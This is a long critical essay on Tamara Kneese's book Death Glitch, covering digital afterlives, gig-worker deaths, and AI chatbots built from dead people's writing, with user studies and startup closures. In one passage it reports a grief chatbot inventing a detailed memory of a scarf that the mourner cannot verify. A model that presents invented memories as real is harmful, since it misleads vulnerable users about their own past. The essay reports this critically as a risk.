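Kneese also studied groups that think about the distant future, including the Long Now Foundation, which the writer Stewart Brand co-founded in 1996. The foundation is building a clock inside a Texas mountain to run for 10,000 years, and has worked on preserving software and reviving extinct species. It plans much further ahead than the startups Kneese describes, but she told the Institute of Network Cultures that the legacy it imagines "does not make room for mourning or death care". She finds its preservation work closer to survivalism, which she says can tend towards eugenics.

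The first criticism is fair if the foundation claims to be planning for humanity as a whole, though it could also apply to a museum or a seed bank. The remark about eugenics is far more serious, and storing records or trying to bring back a lost species is not enough to support it. She would need to show that the foundation ranks some people's survival above others'.

She was warmer about the Mormon Transhumanist Association, an independent group whose members combine Latter-day Saint belief with the hope of overcoming human limits through technology. She met members in Provo in 2019 and attended the group's conference there. In *Making Kin with Chatbots at the End of the World*, a talk to the association, Kneese (2024) said that many transhumanists are deeply individualistic, but that this group had seemed to her "more collective" and more interested in ancestors.

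This interest has a religious basis. Latter-day Saints trace their family trees to perform rites such as baptism on behalf of the dead, and their church has kept vast genealogical records for more than a century. Kneese told the Institute of Network Cultures that this archiving feeds into the members' transhumanism. The church also gives her an example of long-term preservation by an institution that is neither a startup nor a public archive, and whose members have a lasting reason to pay for it. But the ancestors being cared for may not have agreed to it. Jewish groups objected when church members baptized Holocaust victims by proxy, and in 1995 the church agreed to stop. Kneese's impression of the association is based on a short period of fieldwork, and she repeated that impression to an audience of its members.

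Geert Lovink, the Dutch media theorist who interviewed Kneese for the Institute of Network Cultures in May 2024, said the book did not seem to separate the perhaps progressive computing ideas of the hippie era from the reactionary libertarianism of figures such as Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. He suggested that today's right-wing technologists may have no interest in loss or memory and may only want to live as long as they can.

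Kneese answered by citing the historian Fred Turner. He has shown that the "new communalists", who left for rural communes in the 1960s and 1970s and later influenced computing, had libertarian and at times conservative leanings from the start. She said they were not great feminists and were not "hanging out with the Black Panthers a few miles away".

In her reply, she makes a good case that the two groups share a history, but she doesn't show that they want the same things now, and she leaves Lovink's point about indifference to memory largely unanswered. Some of her own material supports him. Brand also co-founded The WELL, whose volunteers she admires, and he has since written a book about maintenance, which she told the Cleveland Review of Books she found "somewhat amusing". Her account of the Mormon transhumanists depends on the kind of distinction between futurists that Lovink was asking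 for.

### The pandemic and the deaths of gig workers

The book's conclusion discusses people who had no time to plan a digital afterlife. During the COVID-19 pandemic, families said goodbye over FaceTime and held funerals on Zoom. Facebook put a notice on its memorialization page warning that requests would take longer than usual. Kneese told Hannabach that the company cited a labor shortage and the number of deaths. She values the notice as a glimpse of the moderators' work. She told the Institute of Network Cultures that the book's closing line, about bodies being "always behind the screen", was a nod to Sarah T. Roberts, a scholar of content moderation.

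Many families also had to raise money for a burial. Kneese had studied crowdfunded funerals, though little of that research made it into the book. She told Hannabach that on crowdfunding sites "the rich tend to get richer", while poor and disabled people often don't get the help they need. One likely reason is that a campaign spreads first among the organizer's friends, and wealthier people tend to have wealthier friends. The family of a low-paid worker who died may therefore raise less than other families despite needing the money more.

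Gig workers are often in this position because delivery companies generally treat couriers as independent contractors, without the health cover or life insurance that an employee might receive. The work can be deadly. In September 2020 a car struck Dede Fredy, an Uber Eats courier, in Sydney, and he died a few days later. He had moved from Indonesia the year before and regularly sent part of his earnings home to his wife and young son.

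Kneese supports the Gig Workers Collective, an American group that campaigns for occupational death benefits, which are paid to the family of someone who dies because of their work. She told the Institute of Network Cultures that death care is an extension of health care. An occupational benefit would do more than a GoFundMe appeal because the family would receive it whether or not their story attracted attention.

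Kneese's phrase "platform necropolitics" fits best here. A company that classifies a courier as a contractor keeps control over pay and delivery times but leaves much of the risk with the courier. If the courier dies, that classification can also leave the family to pay for the funeral.

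## Reviews of the book and AI chatbots of the dead, 2023 to 2026

Reviewers mostly liked *Death Glitch*, and their complaints were largely about what Kneese left out. Gabriel Nicholas, in a Washington Post review quoted in the publisher's description, called it "a compelling collection of case studies". Terence Eden called it "Excellent" on his blog, shkspr.mobi, but found it "rather heavy on the (Marxist) theory" and hard going for casual readers. He took her criticism of smart homes as an attack on himself, and thought it harsh but fair. Readers who share his impatience can skip much of the theory, since the evidence about closed startups and relatives' unpaid upkeep is clear without any knowledge of Marx.

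More fundamentally, Maddalena objects that Kneese writes about ghosts, ritual and "sacred spaces" without a theory of any of them, and never asks what death is or what it means. Maddalena attributes this to the limits of a discipline and hopes philosophers and scholars of religion will take the book up. But the gap affects Kneese's argument that technological solutions are incommensurable with sacred rituals, because readers can't judge that claim without knowing what makes something a ritual. Many families in Japan honor their dead at a small household shrine, and the book offers little basis for deciding whether a chatbot could serve a similar purpose.

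Kneese also says little about what a better system would look like. She ends the chapter on smart homes and futurists by recommending the novelists Octavia Butler and Ursula K. Le Guin as guides to a more collective digital afterlife, but she doesn't turn their ideas into a design. Some companies have looked to the book for practical guidance anyway. Kneese told the Institute of Network Cultures that several had asked her for advice on their business models.

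Her own proposals, regulation and well-funded public archives, address who should be responsible, but not which profiles an archive would accept, who could read them, or what would happen to messages from people who are still alive. In the same interview, she called the neglect of archives a political problem and said she wasn't sure what the solution was. She told the Taipei Times that individuals should list their digital belongings, then decide what to keep and what to delete with the people they will leave behind in mind, though she had not yet made a plan of her own.

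### How a chatbot of the dead works

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the best-known chatbots of the dead, based on his father, Fredric, a conductor who left Vienna after the Nazis arrived in 1938. Fredric died in 1970. He had saved his letters, lectures, notes and journals, and Ray kept them in a storage unit for about fifty years. In 2018 Ray and his daughter Amy, a cartoonist, digitized the writing, and Ray used it to build a program that could answer questions. Morris and Brubaker (2024) note in *Generative Ghosts* that this "Fredbot" replied only with exact quotes from Fredric's papers.

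A *selective* chatbot finds a real statement by the dead person that fits the question. A *generative* chatbot composes new sentences in the person's manner. Kurzweil and Story write in *Chatbots of the dead* that a developer can train a new language model on the person's writing, but this takes a lot of resources. It is simpler to give the writing to an existing chatbot such as ChatGPT and tell it to draw on that material. Some chatbots both quote the person and invent new sentences.

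Fredbot could quote Fredric out of context, but it could not attribute to him an opinion he had never written down. A generative chatbot can comment on last week's news, and nobody can check whether the dead person would have agreed.

### Kneese's case against them

Kneese set out her objections in a 2023 Wired essay with the phrase "a burden for the living" in its title, and in later talks and interviews. Part of the burden is upkeep, because a chatbot needs everything a dead blogger's site needs, plus a working language model. Fredric Kurzweil's papers, by contrast, survived half a century in storage. Kneese told the Institute of Network Cultures that people who live mostly online may leave their descendants no such archive to work from.

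Her next objection is about consent, since Fredric could not have agreed to a chatbot in 1970. Kneese asked the Cleveland Review of Books whether the right to make one should belong to a close relative, a friend, the executor, or perhaps an employer. Even people who loved the same person may disagree. In 2016 Eugenia Kuyda built a chatbot from more than 8,000 lines of messages by her dead friend Roman Mazurenko. Four friends told her it made them uneasy and refused to use it, while his mother found comfort in it and defended it, according to *用AI“复活”家人，似乎不是个好生意* (小金牙, 2026), a Chinese article on the business of AI and grief.

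Fredbot best illustrates Kneese's objection to company control. Amy Kurzweil could not keep a record of its answers or a photo she had taken, even though every sentence in those answers came from her grandfather's papers. Her partner, Jacob, explained that the source material might belong to the family, but the way a company's algorithm rearranged it might not.

Kneese's other example is weaker. In June 2022 Amazon demonstrated an Alexa speaker reading *The Wizard of Oz* to a child in his dead grandmother's voice. In an essay for The Baffler, excerpted by Longreads, Kneese calls this a thin cover for harvesting data from people's homes. Amazon did announce in September 2023 that it would use conversations with Alexa to train its language model. But the grandmother's voice was a prototype, and Kneese only presumes that the training data would include conversations with simulated relatives.

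She also objects that the dead could replace living workers. A studio with a digital copy of a dead actor may hire fewer living ones, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA has bargained over such copies. A University of Helsinki blog post on "dead labour" says that famous people are gaining protection in some places, but little stops anyone from reanimating everyone else. The objection about jobs applies much more to the entertainment business than to families. Fredbot didn't take anyone's job, and Kneese says she is somewhat sympathetic to Ray Kurzweil's quest.

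Kneese's last objection concerns the effect on mourners. She told the Taipei Times that an inherited chatbot could make it hard to move on, and she told the Cleveland Review of Books that people may grieve "a second time" when the company or its technology disappears.

### Energy and "existential risk"

Kneese also takes into account the electricity, water and land that data centers need. The amounts are small for one mourner's chatbot. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours. At that rate, someone who sent fifty messages a day to a chatbot of a dead parent would use about 4.4 kilowatt-hours a year, less than a typical American refrigerator uses in a week. The figure excludes the energy used to train the model, and spoken or video replies would take more. But her complaint is about the AI industry as a whole, and chatbots of the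 dead are a small part of it.

In her 2024 talk to the Mormon transhumanists, Kneese said that "the true existential risk of AI" is its association with climate change and its diversion of resources from people and the planet. Researchers normally use "existential risk" for the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, often because people lose control of it. A month after her talk, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues warned in *Science* that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems. That danger comes from what capable systems might do, so it would remain even if every data center ran on clean power. Climate harm can be serious too, but Kneese gave no reason to dismiss the danger of losing control, so she had no basis for calling climate harm the "true" risk.

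### The chatbot as a prop

In a 2025 essay, Amy Kurzweil and the philosopher Daniel Story defend chatbots of the dead. They argue that critics wrongly assume people should use a chatbot as a stand-in for the person who died. A stand-in that fails to convince is a fraud, and one that succeeds may confuse or isolate the mourner.

Kurzweil and Story would treat the chatbot as a *prop*, the philosopher Kendall Walton's term for an object that guides people's imagination. A letter can also be a prop. When Amy reads a 1967 letter in which her grandmother mentions a ten-cent raise, she imagines her grandmother writing it and her grandfather reading it. Kurzweil and Story compare a chatbot to an actor playing a historical figure. The audience can learn from the performance without mistaking the actor for the person, and a different actor might bring out another side of that person.

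This supplies some of the theory Maddalena wanted and gives a different view of the labor. Someone who makes a chatbot of a grandfather has to decide which letters to include and whether he should sound as he did at work or at home. Kurzweil and Story think these decisions may be more valuable than the finished chatbot. Kneese could fairly reply that choosing the letters is the interesting part of the labor, and that someone will still have to pay for the server ten years later.

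They are close to Kneese's position on commerce. They distrust ready-made chatbots and warn that companies might charge extra for a "caring" personality or reward people for chatting every day. They defend a narrower kind of chatbot than many companies sell, one that its users help to make, can adjust, and understand as a performance.

### What users report

Two studies show how people use these chatbots. In *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026), all of the University of Colorado Boulder, ran sessions with mourners over Zoom. In *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026), of Fudan University in Shanghai, interviewed people who were already using the chatbots.

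| | Boulder | Fudan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 16 people aged 22 to 50 | 26 users in China aged 17 to 40 |
| Time with the chatbot | Two chats of about 20 minutes each | One month to two years |
| Software | GPT-4, given the participant's description of the person | Mostly general assistants, above all Doubao |
| Evidence | Chat logs and interviews | Interviews of 40 minutes to an hour |

Each Boulder participant tried two versions of the chatbot, one that spoke as the dead person in the first person and one that spoke about them in the third. A researcher relayed messages to and from GPT-4 and checked the replies, so each answer took 60 to 90 seconds. Most participants were positive. One woman said of the first-person version that she was "getting the closure I needed so bad". Another, whose grandmother had promised to visit her after death, thanked the chatbot for keeping the promise.

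Tone mattered more to them than accuracy. One man's chatbot got his stepfather's background right but used a greeting the stepfather would never have used, and after that the man couldn't get back into the conversation.

Participants often spoke to the third-person version as if it were the dead person. Several called it "grandma" or "grandpa" right after it had introduced itself as someone else. This casts doubt on Kurzweil and Story's hope that reminders built into a chatbot will stop people from treating it as a replacement. But participants who spoke this way didn't necessarily believe they were talking to the dead person. One reported saying "you" to the chatbot without seeing it as a person, much as people do at a graveside.

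The study cannot show whether the comfort lasted, or whether rereading old letters would have comforted participants as much. All 16 participants had agreed in advance to try such a system. Ten chose a grandparent, nobody chose a spouse or a child, and only two were mourning someone who had died within the past year. Many worried about dependence on a chatbot, though usually for other people rather than themselves. Manning lost his sister more than ten years ago, and he said in CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* that he had thought "surely there is a way that technology can help us" with memorials.

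The Boulder chatbots worked only from what participants had told the researchers, not from the dead person's own messages. Much of the resemblance must therefore have come from the participants' descriptions and imagination, as Kurzweil and Story would expect. The study also suggests that companies may not need a dead person's whole archive to give a mourner some comfort.

Most of the people Li and Lan interviewed also reported relief. When one tried to talk to a friend about her grandfather, the friend told her to move on, whereas a chatbot was always available. Another felt guilty because she had once thought her suffering grandmother might be better off dead. She said the chatbot seemed to forgive her, and added, "I know it is not real."

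These users put a lot of work into their chatbots, choosing which memories to enter, leaving out family secrets, and correcting replies that sounded wrong. One told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Kneese might call this care work, but here the mourners did it for their own comfort.

It can also change how they remember the dead. The same woman said she would gradually forget her father's stern side, because she didn't want him to become like that. Some idealizing may help. The therapist Robert Neimeyer sometimes asks patients to imagine a dead relative healed of the pain they carried in life, he told Scientific American, but his patients know they are imagining.

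The user of a generative chatbot may not know whether a memory it describes is real. One woman showed an old photograph to the chatbot of her grandmother. The chatbot replied that it had been windy that day, and that the woman had refused to wear her scarf and had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had made it up.

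Nobody established whether it had happened, so the memory was not proven false. This is still the most worrying finding in either study, because the Boulder participants cared more about whether a reply felt right than whether it was true, and an invented memory that feels right is hard to catch. Fredbot could not have invented the scarf, so the danger depends on the chatbot's design. Li and Lan acknowledge that recruiting from online forums about digital mourning may have attracted people who were already keen on the technology.

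### When the company closes

Seventeen of the 26 users Li and Lan studied relied at least partly on Doubao, a general assistant made by the Chinese company ByteDance. They didn't need a company that specialized in chatbots of the dead. According to 小金牙, several such companies have struggled.

James Vlahos co-founded HereAfter AI in 2019, after making a "Dadbot" from 203 pages of interviews with his dying father. Customers recorded stories about their lives, and relatives could later ask a question and hear a matching recording. In July 2026 the company announced on its website that it was closing and told customers to email if they wanted their recordings. It had charged between $3.99 and $7.99 a month, or $199.99 once. The single fee saved money over the cheapest monthly plan only after more than four years.

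StoryFile makes interactive videos that answer viewers' questions with clips recorded in advance. In May 2024 it filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganizes. It had raised $9.5 million, but reported assets of at most $500,000 and debts of at least $1 million. Its chief executive at the time, James Fong, said it was building a backup system so that families could still reach their material if the company failed. StoryFile survived, and in May 2026 it announced a digital double of the journalist Kara Swisher for CNN.

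A third company, Eternos, first offered to preserve people's voices and stories for their families. It renamed itself Uare.ai and announced $10.3 million in funding in November 2025. It now mainly seeks living creators and professionals who want to sell their knowledge through an AI double, and its professional plan costs $199.99 a month. Three companies are too few to estimate a failure rate, but their troubles resemble those of earlier digital estate startups.

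HereAfter's customers can keep the recordings of the person's real voice, but they can no longer ask questions. Melissa Lunardini of the grief-support service Help Texts told Rolling Stone that people who lose access may feel they have lost the person again. Users of a generative chatbot would have less to keep, because the dead person never said most of its lines. Those who rely on a general assistant could also lose a familiar voice if the developer changes the model, even if no company closes.

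Some users may be ready to stop using a chatbot before the company shuts it down. Anthony, a 55-year-old laboratory technician, spent $30 to create a chatbot of a relative who had died in 2024 and with whom he used to paint and drink every month. He asked it for dating advice and talked with it about the relative's blues band. He still fears forgetting their time together, but he has thought about canceling, and he told the chatbot that perhaps he could slowly let go. A service that lasts two years might be enough for him. Amy Kurzweil used Fredbot to talk with a grandfather who had died before she was born, which was possible only because her father had kept the grandfather's papers for half a century.
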